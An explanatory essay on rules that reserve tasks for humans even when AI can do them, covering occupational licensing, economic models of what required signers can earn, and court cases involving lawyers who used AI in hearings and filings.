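# Roles that law and institutions reserve for humans when AI can do the work

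## What it means for a task to require a human

Software can draft a motion (a written request for a court ruling), but a person whom the court recognises, usually a licensed lawyer, must file it. Laws, contracts and institutional rules reserve many other steps for people. For example, a physician signs the diagnosis, an engineer stamps the structural plans, and a company officer certifies the filing to the regulator. Many of these rules are older than computers and were meant to keep out unqualified people. They now keep out AI systems too, including those that do the work competently.

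A human chokepoint is a step in a process that legally or institutionally requires a human, even if AI could perform it. Filing a motion is a chokepoint, but drafting one never was, even though drafting takes more skill.

*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the motion to answer Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Zuckerberg had asked newspaper readers to imagine that everyone owned a superintelligent lawyer, and predicted that justice would become fairer and faster. Rinehart replied that such a lawyer is of little use while a human lawyer has to file the papers. He also pointed to research that credits lawyers' advantage to their skill with procedures and institutional relationships more than to their knowledge of the law. This second argument is weaker than the first, because an AI system could learn court procedure but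 could not become a member of the bar just by learning.

### Why a person stays in a task

A person may stay in a task because AI cannot yet do it, because customers prefer a person, or because the result counts only if a person produced it. Roofing is an example of the first. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) had three language models rate 19,281 work tasks from a US government database, and used the ratings to score each occupation from 0 to 100 for how much of it AI could do. Between the years before chatbots and the arrival of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision), the score rose by 64.7 points for computer programmers and 9.5 for roofers. A concert singer is an example of the second, if the audience wants a human. The court motion belongs to the third group, as does every role discussed from here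 on.

A rule is the reason a task requires a human if somebody would still have to be there even when a machine did the job perfectly and customers did not mind it. Better technology removes the need for human ability, and a change of taste removes customers' preference for a human, but a rule lasts until someone with the authority to change it does so, which could be in the next legislative session or never. The reasons often overlap. A therapist may be better than the software, be the one the client wants to talk to, and hold a licence that the software cannot get.

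Dominski and colleagues made almost the same distinctions. For each part of a task, they asked the language models whether a human does it more effectively, whether law or an institution requires a human, or whether the work loses its value when AI does it. They divided one category of human advantage, "institutional authority", into hard and soft constraints. Under a hard constraint, law or regulation requires a human as the responsible decision-maker, signatory or fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in another's interest). Their examples include an accountant who certifies financial statements and a judge who issues a ruling. Under a soft constraint, clients, patients or the public expect a human and would give the result less credit without one, though no law requires it. Examples include a chief executive who presents earnings to shareholders and a teacher who leads a class.

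The line between hard and soft constraints is less clear than the examples suggest. The soft list includes an elected official casting a vote, but a parliament would hardly count a vote that software cast on its own, so this constraint looks about as hard as any. A chokepoint can also exist without a statute, as when a church treats a ceremony as void unless a member of the clergy conducts it. A mere preference, such as shareholders wanting to hear from the chief executive, does not create a chokepoint.

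Legislatures can also create a hard constraint where none existed. Rinehart counts seven US states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.

### Five kinds of requirement

The rules attach to people at different points. Rinehart distinguishes five:

- Who may act. An occupational licence is a government's permission to perform an activity that the law defines, such as medicine or surveying. Rinehart regards this as the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for the licence on its own.
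- Who must be involved. Staffing rules set a number of people. Freight trains in the United States must have two crew members on board, while European countries have gone to one.
- Who decides. Software may recommend, but only a human may issue the decision that has legal effect. A doctor makes the final diagnosis even if an AI system summarised all the evidence.
- Who controls the machine. Someone must occupy the post even if he or she does almost nothing in ordinary operation. Automated systems often fly commercial aircraft, and the aircraft still need a pilot and a copilot.
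- Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and its clients, must supervise its trading algorithms.

A rule can apply to a job in any of these ways, and one job can involve several of them. An airline pilot, for example, holds a licence, fills a place in a required crew, controls the aircraft and is responsible for the flight.

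Whether licences are the strongest form of human requirement depends on what they are meant to exclude. Rinehart describes a North Carolina case in which a federal district court upheld a state restriction on drone operators, accepting that their maps and models amounted to surveying, which requires a licence in that state. Rinehart reads the case as a sign that courts are reluctant to let automation bypass licensing laws, but it seems to show something narrower, because the restriction applied to people who flew drones without a surveyor's licence. A licensed surveyor could presumably have made the same maps with the same drone. A licence requirement excludes both machines and unlicensed people, but it lets the licence holder delegate as much of the work as the profession's rules allow. A staffing rule covers fewer jobs but is stricter, because a rule that requires two people in the cab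 can only be met by putting a second person there.

### How much work the requirements cover

Rinehart estimates that around a fifth of all jobs require formal certification. Official figures support him if "certification" means a licence, which a government agency awards and which gives legal authority to work in an occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6 percent of employed people in the United States held a licence, or about 35.3 million of 163.5 million. Including people who hold only a certification, which comes from a private body and carries no such authority, raises the share to 24.0 percent.

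Those figures count people who hold a licence, some of whom may not need it for their present job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Credentials* instead counts people whose job requires a licence, who made up 19.1 percent of civilian workers in 2023. Both measures therefore put the share at about a fifth. The rise to that level began well before AI could do any of this work. The R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* puts the licensed share of US workers at 5 percent in the 1950s.

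Licences are spread very unevenly across occupations, and not in proportion to what AI can do. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technicians held one in 2025, compared with 59.8 percent of workers in legal occupations, 8.9 percent in office and administrative support, and 6.4 percent in computing and mathematics. Dominski and colleagues found that AI's reach into legal and office work grew by similar amounts, around 41 points on their scale, yet legal workers are far more likely than office workers to hold a licence.

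Employment has also moved differently in the two fields. Dominski and colleagues estimate that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 for every 12 points or so that an occupation's score had risen. Office and administrative support accounted for 42 percent of that estimate. In legal occupations, the number of young workers did not fall relative to what the statistical model predicted. Licensing cannot explain the whole pattern, because sales and management held up in the same way, and only 14.7 and 18.0 percent of people in those occupations, respectively, have a licence.

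As a count of chokepoints, a fifth of jobs is too high in one respect and too low in another. It is too low because many required people need no licence. A corporate officer signs a filing because of the office they hold. Rhode Island, in Rinehart's account, requires grocery stores to keep one staffed checkout open for every three self-checkouts in operation, and cashiers need no licence. Even in trades that people think of as licensed, individual workers often do not need a licence themselves. Rinehart lists electricians and plumbers among those who need licences, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found a licence requirement for only 35.8 percent of electricians and 38.3 percent of plumbers and pipefitters. Some of the others presumably work under an employer's licence or in places that do not require one.

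The fifth is too high because a licensed person spends much of the day on tasks that no rule reserves. Dominski and colleagues give a worked example, the preparation of a tax return, with one language model's estimates of how the time divides:

| Step | Share of the task's time | Could an AI agent complete it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 20% | Yes |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | Yes |
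| Enter the data into tax software | 20% | Yes |
| Review the completed return | 15% | Yes |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | No |
| Authorise the return for submission | 8% | No |

On these numbers, the chokepoint, authorisation, takes up 8 percent of the original job. If AI did the first four steps, authorisation would take no longer than before but would make up 40 percent of the remaining human time. It might even take less time, since by the same model's estimate an agent could save 35 percent of it.

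The table records a language model's judgement, not timings of tax preparers at work. Such ratings are also hard to use for finding out which tasks the law protects, because Dominski and colleagues had already told the raters that AI agents cannot replace tasks that need a professional licence, legal authority or fiduciary responsibility. A rater that then marks authorisation as human work is partly repeating its instructions. The final score also combines institutional authority with physical skill, personal relationships and expert judgement, so it does not separately measure the work that only a rule reserves for humans.

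The closest available measure of how much working time the chokepoints occupy is the 6.1 percent of all task time that went to "decision and judgment", meaning work whose product is the decision itself. But this includes choices such as a project's priorities, which no law reserves for anyone. For the economy as a whole, there is a good figure for licences but only this rough one for time spent at chokepoints.

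### Four questions about a required role

If we know only that a rule requires a human, we know little about how valuable the human is to the process or what power the role carries. Both depend on the answers to four questions, which can differ greatly between two roles that look alike on paper.

Tasks that require a human differ in what the human must do. A doctor who has the final word on a diagnosis might go back over the evidence, or might read the AI system's summary and sign. Both are sign-off, the act by which an authorised human makes the work of other people or of software legally effective. Sign-off becomes rubber-stamping when the signer examines the work too little to be able to reject it. A rule that requires only a signature does not distinguish rubber-stamping from proper review. A pilot has a different kind of duty, which is mostly to stay ready to take over.

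The required time is the number of minutes of a person's time that a rule, as applied, requires for each unit of output. Rhode Island's checkout rule sets a fixed ratio of staffed checkouts to self-checkouts, so a store that doubles its self-checkouts may have to double its staffed ones. An officer's certificate, by contrast, covers a whole filing whether it has ten pages or ten thousand, so AI could add pages without adding signatures.

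Required time is different from the time it takes to qualify. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, where a licence took time of its own to obtain, the median was 6.5 days for insurance sales agents and four years for electricians. That wait limits how many people can hold the role, but not how much work each of them can approve in a day.

Roles reserved for humans differ in whether the person can stop the process by refusing. If only a doctor may issue the diagnosis and the doctor declines, the software's recommendation has no legal effect, at least until the patient finds a doctor who agrees with it. A cashier in Rhode Island can't block a purchase this way, because customers can keep paying at the machines. The store may have to close three machines if the cashier walks out, though, which gives cashiers some leverage as a group. The difference matters for human agency, which is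 people's effective power to decide, refuse and change course, not just their being present or paid.

Sometimes only a legislature can remove the requirement for a human. In other cases, a court may strike down the rule, the parties to a contract may renegotiate it, or a regulator may grant a waiver, which suspends a requirement for a named party or trial. Dominski and colleagues warned their raters that institutional advantages can shift when legal frameworks change, and told them to judge by present institutions.

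A requirement can also stop ensuring that a human does the work without any change to its text. Rinehart expects that the political system will have to decide whether an AI can hold a licence, certify a decision, bear legal responsibility or represent someone before the state. If AIs could hold licences, existing licensing laws would no longer guarantee a human.

People who agree on these facts disagree about whether required roles keep power with people. Some think they do, because a person whose consent is required can refuse. Others think the roles only delay the loss of that power, and interpret them through gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their participation.

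## What a required human can earn

A rule that reserves a step for humans guarantees that someone will perform it, but the step may still pay poorly or provide work for only a few people. Court filings are again an example.

### Required time and demand

If competition holds the price of a service down to what it costs to provide, then

price = wage × required time + AI cost

Required time is counted in hours here, and AI cost means the computing bill for everything else.

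In an invented example, clients buy one million filings a year. Each takes a lawyer 5 hours at $200 an hour, so a filing costs $1,000 and lawyers work 5 million hours a year. AI then does the research and drafting for $20 of computing per filing, which leaves the lawyer six minutes of checking and signing. Those six minutes cost another $20, and the price drops to $40.

Each filing now uses one fiftieth of the lawyer time it used before, so lawyers work as many hours as before only if clients buy fifty times as many filings. How many they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the wage stays at $200 and the elasticity is the same at every price. The price has fallen to one twenty-fifth of its earlier level, so purchases grow by a factor of 25 raised to the power of the elasticity.

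| Price elasticity | Filings a year | Lawyer-hours a year | Change in lawyer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 million | 0.5 million | 90% fall |
| 1 | 25 million | 2.5 million | 50% fall |
| 1.5 | 125 million | 12.5 million | 2.5-fold rise |

Lawyers break even when the elasticity of demand is about 1.2. At an elasticity of 1, clients spend the same billion dollars whatever the price, but half of it now goes to computing, leaving only half for lawyers.

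It is hard to know which row is realistic. An elasticity estimated from clients who pay about $1,000 is a poor guide to what people would do at $40. The effect of price on demand probably also differs by type of filing. The number of deaths limits probate filings, whereas claims against landlords could multiply if they became cheaper to bring. The bottom row also assumes that courts could handle 125 million filings, but judges might run out of time long before that.

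Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects many professionals to become a "human veneer" for AI. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would pass on the software's advice, knowing that their own judgement would often make it worse. In the example's terms, they would be required humans whose required time has shrunk to almost nothing.

### Limits on entry

The table kept the wage at $200, as though lawyers with too little to do could always find other work at that rate. Now suppose instead that licensed lawyers supply exactly 5 million hours a year, all of them in use, and that the elasticity is 1. Clients then spend $1 billion a year at any price. If each filing requires h hours, the lawyers can sign 5 million ÷ h filings, which makes the price $200 × h. Taking off the $20 for computing and dividing by h gives

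hourly wage = 200 − 20/h

If the law requires one hour of a lawyer's time per filing, the wage is $180 an hour. It falls to $160 at half an hour per filing, $100 at twelve minutes and zero at six minutes. At six minutes, the lawyers can sign 50 million filings a year, and the clients' $1 billion just covers the computing, so nothing is left to pay for the signatures even though the law still requires them.

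Some lawyers would leave before their pay fell to zero. If they could earn $80 an hour elsewhere, they would start to leave once required time fell below ten minutes. Scarcity rent is whatever they earn above $80 because the law limits the number of lawyers. With a full required hour, the rent is $100 of the $180, and it falls to zero at ten minutes.

Lawyers could earn money from the signature again if the profession were smaller. If they supply only 2.5 million hours, the formula becomes 400 − 20/h, and a six-minute signature earns $200 an hour. The profession then takes in $500 million a year, while one twice its size would take in nothing. If a full hour were required, halving the profession would raise its total income by only $50 million. Licence holders therefore gain more from keeping newcomers out as AI shortens the work.

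Rhode Island's rule on staffed checkouts, by contrast, requires a great deal of cashiers' time. AI cannot shorten that time, because someone has to be at a staffed checkout for as long as it is open. But almost anyone is allowed to do the job, so stores do not have to pay cashiers more than they could earn elsewhere.

If demand is elastic enough, the hourly wage can rise at first as the required time falls. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same 5 million hours would earn about $322 each when a filing requires one hour, and about $537 when it requires six minutes. But the wage reaches zero when the required time falls to about 51 seconds, because computing costs $20 per filing and the price can't go below that. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage would be only $20 an hour even when each filing requires one hour.

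The requirement itself was the same in all these cases, so a profession that wants to protect its income has reason to care about a rule's details, such as whether it requires a meeting with the client or just a signature.

### When computing can do all the work

The example took as given the wage that lawyers could earn elsewhere. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what would set wages throughout an economy in which computers can do everything. He assumes that every kind of work, including physical work, will eventually take only a finite amount of computing to reproduce, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the amount of computing grows without limit. Firms would not automate everything at once, because computing is scarce at any moment and is more valuable in some uses than in others.

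In this model, bottleneck work is work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, unless the value of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and decision-making. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work as examples, and warns that the boundary between the two kinds will depend on future tastes and technology.

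He argues that the economy will eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose people kept one kind of bottleneck work to themselves and computers did the rest. The computers' output would grow every year, while the human output would stay the same because the supply of human labour is fixed. An extra unit of the human work would become more and more valuable. At some point, computing power would be worth more doing that work than in any other use, and firms would move it there. People could continue to do the same work alongside the machines, but the supply of human labour would no longer limit economic growth.

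Wages then depend on how much computing a person saves. If a machine could do an hour of someone's work using computing worth, say, $3 in its next best use, an employer would pay $3 for the hour. People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them, because otherwise employers would save money by automating the work. Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (2026), presented this part of the model as a reason why most jobs would survive. Restrepo writes more cautiously that much of today's work "may never be automated". The cost of computing would still limit pay in the jobs that survive.

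That ceiling makes labour's share of national income fall towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for one human brain, 10^21 for all the computers in the world today, and perhaps 10^54 in the very long run. By these figures, eight billion brains have far more computing power than all existing computers, but in the long run they would make up less than one part in 10^26 of the total. The model describes the economy's long-run state but does not predict when the economy will reach it.

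Workers' pay can hold steady or rise even as their share of income falls. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model never drop below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as before, and earn more. When he adds scientific research done by AI, better technology raises what each unit of computing can produce. By his formula, wages rise with that productivity, though far more slowly than total output.

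The guarantee covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. Restrepo notes that it also fails if workers in the zone need land or other scarce inputs that the AGI economy uses. This may be why Korinek is more pessimistic. In his model, people and machines do the same work and both need ordinary capital, and wages fall as machines multiply. In one scenario, full automation arrives within 20 years and output growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete.

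Some workers could do very well before their jobs are fully automated. If computing is plentiful but automation still requires better software, people who do bottleneck work that only humans can do earn a premium until software can do all their tasks. Lichtenberg sees something similar in American construction, where workers on data centres earn about 32 percent more than workers on other projects, according to the hiring platform Skillit. The comparison is loose, since a building boom would raise their pay regardless of what AI could do.

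### If the law reserved one bottleneck

Restrepo does not model a law that forbids automating a bottleneck, so what follows is inference from his definitions. Such a law would have the same effect as a discovery that no amount of computing could do the work. Firms could no longer move computing to that work when it became most valuable there. Either growth would stop at the limit set by the people who do the reserved work, or it would continue and the value of an hour of their work would rise without limit. Either way, the cost of computing would no longer cap their wage.

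Required humans' share of national income would depend on how well the economy could manage with less of their work. If nothing could replace that work, they would end up with nearly all income. If other work could partly replace it, their wages might rise for ever while their share shrank towards zero.

The law would have to require human time for each unit of output. If it required only a signature, the same people could sign more each time AI shortened the check, and their output would grow along with the computing. Their wages would then come under the same pressure as those of the lawyers with six-minute filings.

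Who gained would depend on whether entry to the reserved work was limited. If anyone could do the work, people would move into it from other jobs until pay evened out, and workers in general would share the gain. If the work required a licence, the gain would stay with licence holders.

The reserved work would also have to be a bottleneck. If judicial work is supplementary, as Restrepo suggests, a law that kept it human would remove the cap on judges' pay, but economic growth would not necessarily keep raising that pay. His classification is open to doubt, because an economy with many more contracts probably has many more disputes that somebody has to settle.

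The law would also come under more pressure the better it worked, because everyone who had to buy the reserved work would pay more for it each year and have a growing reason to lobby for repeal or buy from a country without the law. Korinek counts legal requirements among the temporary barriers to automation and expects society to eventually reconsider which positions need a natural person.

### Comparative advantage, preference and morality

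People might keep paid work without any legal requirement. The economist Daniel Susskind names comparative advantage, preference and morality as three limits to automation that could leave work for people even if machines were more productive at every task.

Whoever gives up the least other work by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms, and a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both. But having the machine clean a room means giving up ten reports, while having the person clean it means giving up only one, so it makes sense for the person to clean and the machine to write.

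This argument shows that the person has something useful to do, but Susskind himself says it does not show that the work would pay a living wage. The machine cleans a room in a tenth of an hour, so nobody would pay a cleaner more per room than six minutes of machine time costs. As machines get cheaper, the most a cleaner can earn per room falls too. Korinek points to horses, which always had a comparative advantage over people in something but still lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is far larger than the other, it can produce every good and set all the prices, and computing would be the larger partner.

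Customers' preference for humans is a stronger support for wages. Some customers care how something was made or done as well as how good it is. Susskind's examples include hand-tailored suits and chess, which became more popular than ever after computers had overtaken the best human players. He also argues that a dying patient may want someone who can feel for them, and software that only recognises emotions cannot. Korinek adds athletes, dancers and religious ministers.

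In the price formula, a preference for human-made services protects required time better than most legal requirements do. A therapy client is buying an hour of a person's attention, so a therapist who cut the hour to six minutes would be selling less of it. Someone who needs a court filing mostly wants the filing, and is glad if the lawyer takes six minutes. But preference does nothing to limit entry. If millions of people lost other work and became therapists or tailors, pay would fall unless demand grew as fast.

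The preference for a human can also weaken. Susskind doubts that people would insist on a human doctor however good the software became. Restrepo makes the same point by imagining an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and asking who would still insist on a human. Perhaps many people would, but their choice would depend partly on price, and they would give up more by insisting on a human each time the software improved.

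The moral limit concerns tasks that people think a human ought to perform, whatever customers would like. The standard examples are sentencing a criminal and deciding to fire a weapon. Susskind separates arguments about results from arguments about the process itself. The argument that judges should be human because humans can explain their decisions is about results, so it fails once software explains its decisions better. No improvement in software would refute the view that only a fellow human may judge a person, because that view is about the process.

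Even a moral argument that holds however good machines become doesn't create paid work by itself. The people who hold the moral view are often not the ones buying the service, and an employer who doesn't share it would use the software. So the moral limit usually needs a law or an institution to give it economic force. Pay then depends, as in any other reserved role, on how much human time is required and how restricted entry is. The moral argument does give legislators a reason to require more than a signature, since a judge who signs without thinking doesn't provide the human judgement for which the role was reserved.

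### Checking as the scarce work

Restrepo assumes that computing can reproduce all work, including checking what computers have done. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue instead that checking will stay scarce when almost everything else is cheap, and that human work will still matter to the economy.

Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost of verifying the result is

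wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right. A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment can take years to succeed or fail. Experience shortens this delay, because an expert can often recognize a mistake before its effects appear. But people acquire experience slowly, and each person has limited time to use it.

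Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more to check than the responsible firm will pay. A firm may use AI for them anyway if other people would bear most of the damage from a failure. So a need for checking does not by itself create paid jobs. Firms hire expert checkers where the law or an insurer makes failure expensive for them, as in healthcare and finance, and skip the check where nobody holds them to account.

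The price formula is also incomplete, because it counts only the lawyer's time. Catalini and colleagues argue that a client who hires an expert is paying for someone to answer for the outcome, however short the inspection. A signer could then charge well for a very short review, but part of that fee would only cover expected losses. If one filing in a thousand led to a $20,000 claim (invented numbers again), the signer would need $20 a filing to break even. Any profit would probably go to whoever could afford to pay the claims, and the paper predicts that a few large firms would dominate this business.

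Its best-known claim is about where future experts come from. Juniors learn by doing routine work, and routine work is what firms automate first. In the simplest version of the model, the stock of experience grows with time spent on routine work and deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. The stock settles at

experience = (routine work + practice) ÷ rate of loss

Suppose a profession gains 8 units of experience a year from routine work and 2 from practice, and loses a tenth of its total experience annually. Its experience settles at 100. If AI takes over three quarters of the routine work, experience settles at 40, and every check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this loss the "Missing Junior Loop". Practice in simulations could make up for it, but someone would have to pay for training that juniors used to get while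 earning a wage. The paper also describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior experts' corrections become training data for the systems that later replace them.

The evidence for the claim about juniors is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That shows a fall in juniors, but it will take years to learn whether it leads to fewer experts. In law, Dominski and colleagues' estimates don't yet show even a fall in juniors.

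The equation also omits what juniors learn by checking AI's work. If reviewing a hundred AI drafts teaches a young lawyer as much as writing ten, the loss of experience is much smaller than the model implies. Firms in the model can use AI to check AI, but human checking remains scarce partly because the paper assumes that the AI checker would share most of the blind spots of the system it checks. That seems plausible for two copies of the same AI system, but less so for systems that different companies have built in different ways.

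If the junior claim is right, the remaining experts could earn more, because fewer juniors today would mean fewer licensed seniors later. In the filings example, halving the supply of lawyers raised the wage for a six-minute signature from nothing to $200 an hour. But if the licensing board kept up numbers by admitting people with less practice, there would be plenty of lawyers to sign and the scarcity rent would disappear. Each lawyer would also be less able to notice what was wrong with a filing.

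## Lawyers who must appear in court

US courts accept filings and arguments from licensed lawyers representing others and from individuals representing themselves. A federal statute lets parties conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel". Applying that statute, the US District Court for the District of Idaho explained that a company must hire a lawyer because it is an artificial entity and cannot plead a case in person.

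Companies and other artificial entities may appear in US federal courts only through licensed counsel. The usual authority for this rule is the Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993). A council of prisoners wanted to sue without paying court fees, a privilege for poor litigants. The justices decided that only human beings could have the privilege, partly because Congress seemed to have in mind people who could go to court without a lawyer.

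A non-lawyer may not represent a company in federal court, even if he is its president and main shareholder, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2004). In a later case about a property in Houston, Circuit Judge Murphy dismissed a company's appeal because the man who signed its papers was not a lawyer. Some state courts are less strict. Wisconsin's small claims courts, for example, let non-lawyers represent companies.

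A company run entirely by software would presumably need a lawyer too. The federal court in *Robinson v. Jewell* quoted the Supreme Court's view that the reasoning behind this requirement covers "all artificial entities", and applied it to an Indian tribe. A company with no human staff seems to have an even weaker case for an exemption than a community of human beings. It would be shut out of federal court only if every lawyer refused to represent it.

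### From the courtroom to legal advice

Many states once let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire granted the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution extended it to every voter (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). States that restricted the practice were worried about unlicensed people representing others in court. In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court refused a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

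In the late nineteenth century, legal work spread into business deals and paperwork, and companies began to do it without lawyers. In 1917, Illinois banned companies from providing legal services to customers. The unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal work done for another person without the licence the jurisdiction requires, now covers much more than speaking in court. Bibas (2025), a federal appeals judge, writes in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* that many US courts tell their clerks to say nothing to people without lawyers, in case a helpful tip counts as practising law.

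England reserves less legal work than Illinois. Its Legal Services Act 2007 makes the "conduct of litigation" a reserved activity, but according to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), this probably doesn't include giving legal advice about court proceedings, writing to the opponent or gathering evidence. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover software that advises an English litigant, while in Illinois the same advice could expose the software's owner to a lawsuit.

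A rule about advice covers far more working hours than a rule about filings. It is also harder to enforce, because a court can see who signed a document but usually not who told the signer what to write.

### A lawyer who read from his phone

Legislators wrote the rules on court appearances when lawyers more or less had to think of their own answers to a judge's questions. In November 2026, Tom Applewhite appeared in federal court in East St Louis, Illinois, for Darren Huffman, who had sued United States Steel, alleging that it failed to accommodate his disability and retaliated against him. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed that almost every time she asked a question, Applewhite typed on his phone and read out what appeared. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*, he told her that he had worked until the night before to make sure the AI system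 was accurate, and that it was a closed system drawing on a decade of case records. She told him to argue the case himself, but he seemed to keep using AI until the hearing ended.

Rosenstengel's order of 30 November imposed no sanction. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that she instead changed the guidelines for her own courtroom. Lawyers and self-represented litigants may no longer use AI there while presenting an argument or during a trial. The order ended with a footnote asking any AI agent that read it to remind users that courts generally disapprove of the practice.

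Applewhite had met the requirement that a licensed lawyer appear, and the court could have held him responsible by fining him. But he did not seem to be using a lawyer's judgment about what to say. The best answer to a judge is sometimes a concession, and whether to concede depends on what the client wants and can bear to lose. Rosenstengel complained in her order, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, that Applewhite never seemed to pause to check whether an answer was accurate or whether an argument served his client. If that is right, the requirement protected very little at that hearing beyond the court's ability to punish someone.

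She also wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems are not licensed attorneys in any district. This argument is weaker, because a paralegal who passes a lawyer a note during a hearing has no licence either, and the important thing is that the lawyer thinks before reading the note aloud. The lack of a licence also doesn't explain why the ban covers self-represented litigants, who don't need one. The ban is also broader than her complaint. She contrasted Applewhite's conduct with using AI to search the record faster, but the wording quoted in The Straits Times rules out any use of AI while someone is arguing.

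Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly, and argued that it could help employees take on companies with far greater resources. He has a point, because a large company can send a team of lawyers who have divided the record among them, while an employee may have only one lawyer. But the company's lawyers can buy the same software, so AI narrows the gap only where it replaces something the company was already paying for, such as a colleague at the table who knows every document. The ban doesn't cover preparation before the hearing, when AI can still do much of that colleague's work. Huffman's case neither supports nor undermines Applewhite's argument. Huffman lost, but Rosenstengel stressed that AI had nothing to do with her decision, and she found no invented citations in his written papers.

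A New York appeals court had already rejected a more open attempt. According to Black Enterprise's *Tech Founder Attempts To Use AI Lawyer To Argue His Appeal* (2025), Jerome Dewald, who had had throat cancer and was representing himself, had permission to play a recorded video. In it, an AI-generated man began to argue the appeal. A judge asked whether this was counsel, stopped the video when Dewald explained, and let him continue in person. She complained that he had misled the court, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if he had asked permission to use the avatar.

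Lawyers can also sign written work that they haven't read. In a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides filed papers that cited cases invented by AI. One lawyer on each side had used AI without checking the result, and another had signed electronically without reviewing the filing. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) quotes Judge Sharion Aycock, who called the case a prime example of the danger of "serving as a rubberstamp". According to a lawyer who followed the case, the penalties included fines of $1,000 to $3,500 and a two-year disqualification from practising in the district.

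The court discovered this rubber-stamping only because the AI's citations were false. Courts can punish bad results much more easily than a failure to read, so as AI makes fewer mistakes, they will probably catch fewer of the lawyers who sign without reading.

One argument for requiring a lawyer is that lawyers are bound by an oath. In 2023, Judge Starr, a federal judge in Texas, objected to AI-written briefs because the systems "in their current states" invented things and were biased. Fortune's *Prone to hallucinations and bias* (2023) reports that he added that lawyers swear to uphold the law and represent their clients, whereas AI owes allegiance to neither. That difference would remain even if better software stopped inventing cases. However, an oath protects a client only if the person who swore it has some influence over what the court hears.

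### Doing the work and being responsible for it

Rosenstengel expected the lawyer to do the thinking in person, but English courts have long let solicitors delegate much more. In 2026 the Court of Appeal had to decide how much they may delegate.

In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys pursued two former clients over fees through another firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* recounts that Peter Middleton, who ran commercial litigation at Goldsmith Bowers but held no practising certificate, started the court proceedings. In 2025, the High Court decided that staff like him could support a solicitor conducting litigation, but committed a crime if they conducted it themselves, even under supervision.

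The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026. The Act makes it an offence for an unauthorised person to "carry on" the conduct of litigation. In the leading judgment in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*, Birss (2026) read the "conduct of litigation" as the tasks themselves, such as issuing a claim, and "carry on" as directing, controlling and being responsible for those tasks. So Middleton could do the work while his supervising solicitor, who discussed individual cases with him and met him every month, carried it on. Birss found support in an 1888 case in which a solicitor's clerk worked at an office in the City of London but did not "carry on business" there, because the business was the solicitor's.

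The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had argued that a solicitor must approve the documents before each claim goes to court. At first it said this applied even when a deadline was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor, but it later accepted an exception for simple cases such as routine debt claims. Birss decided that the Act contains no such general rule. Some steps need approval in advance, but for routine work it may be enough for the solicitor to meet staff regularly and read a sample of their work. He left the details to the regulators.

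Coupland (2026) confirms in *Mazur* that nobody will appeal the ruling further. The ruling also protects law centres, which give free legal help. At these centres, one authorised lawyer may supervise up to five unauthorised staff with their own caseloads, according to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026).

For routine claims in England, a human must be responsible for every document but does not have to read every one. If a lawyer takes six minutes to check a filing but checks only one in twenty, the average time falls to 18 seconds per filing.

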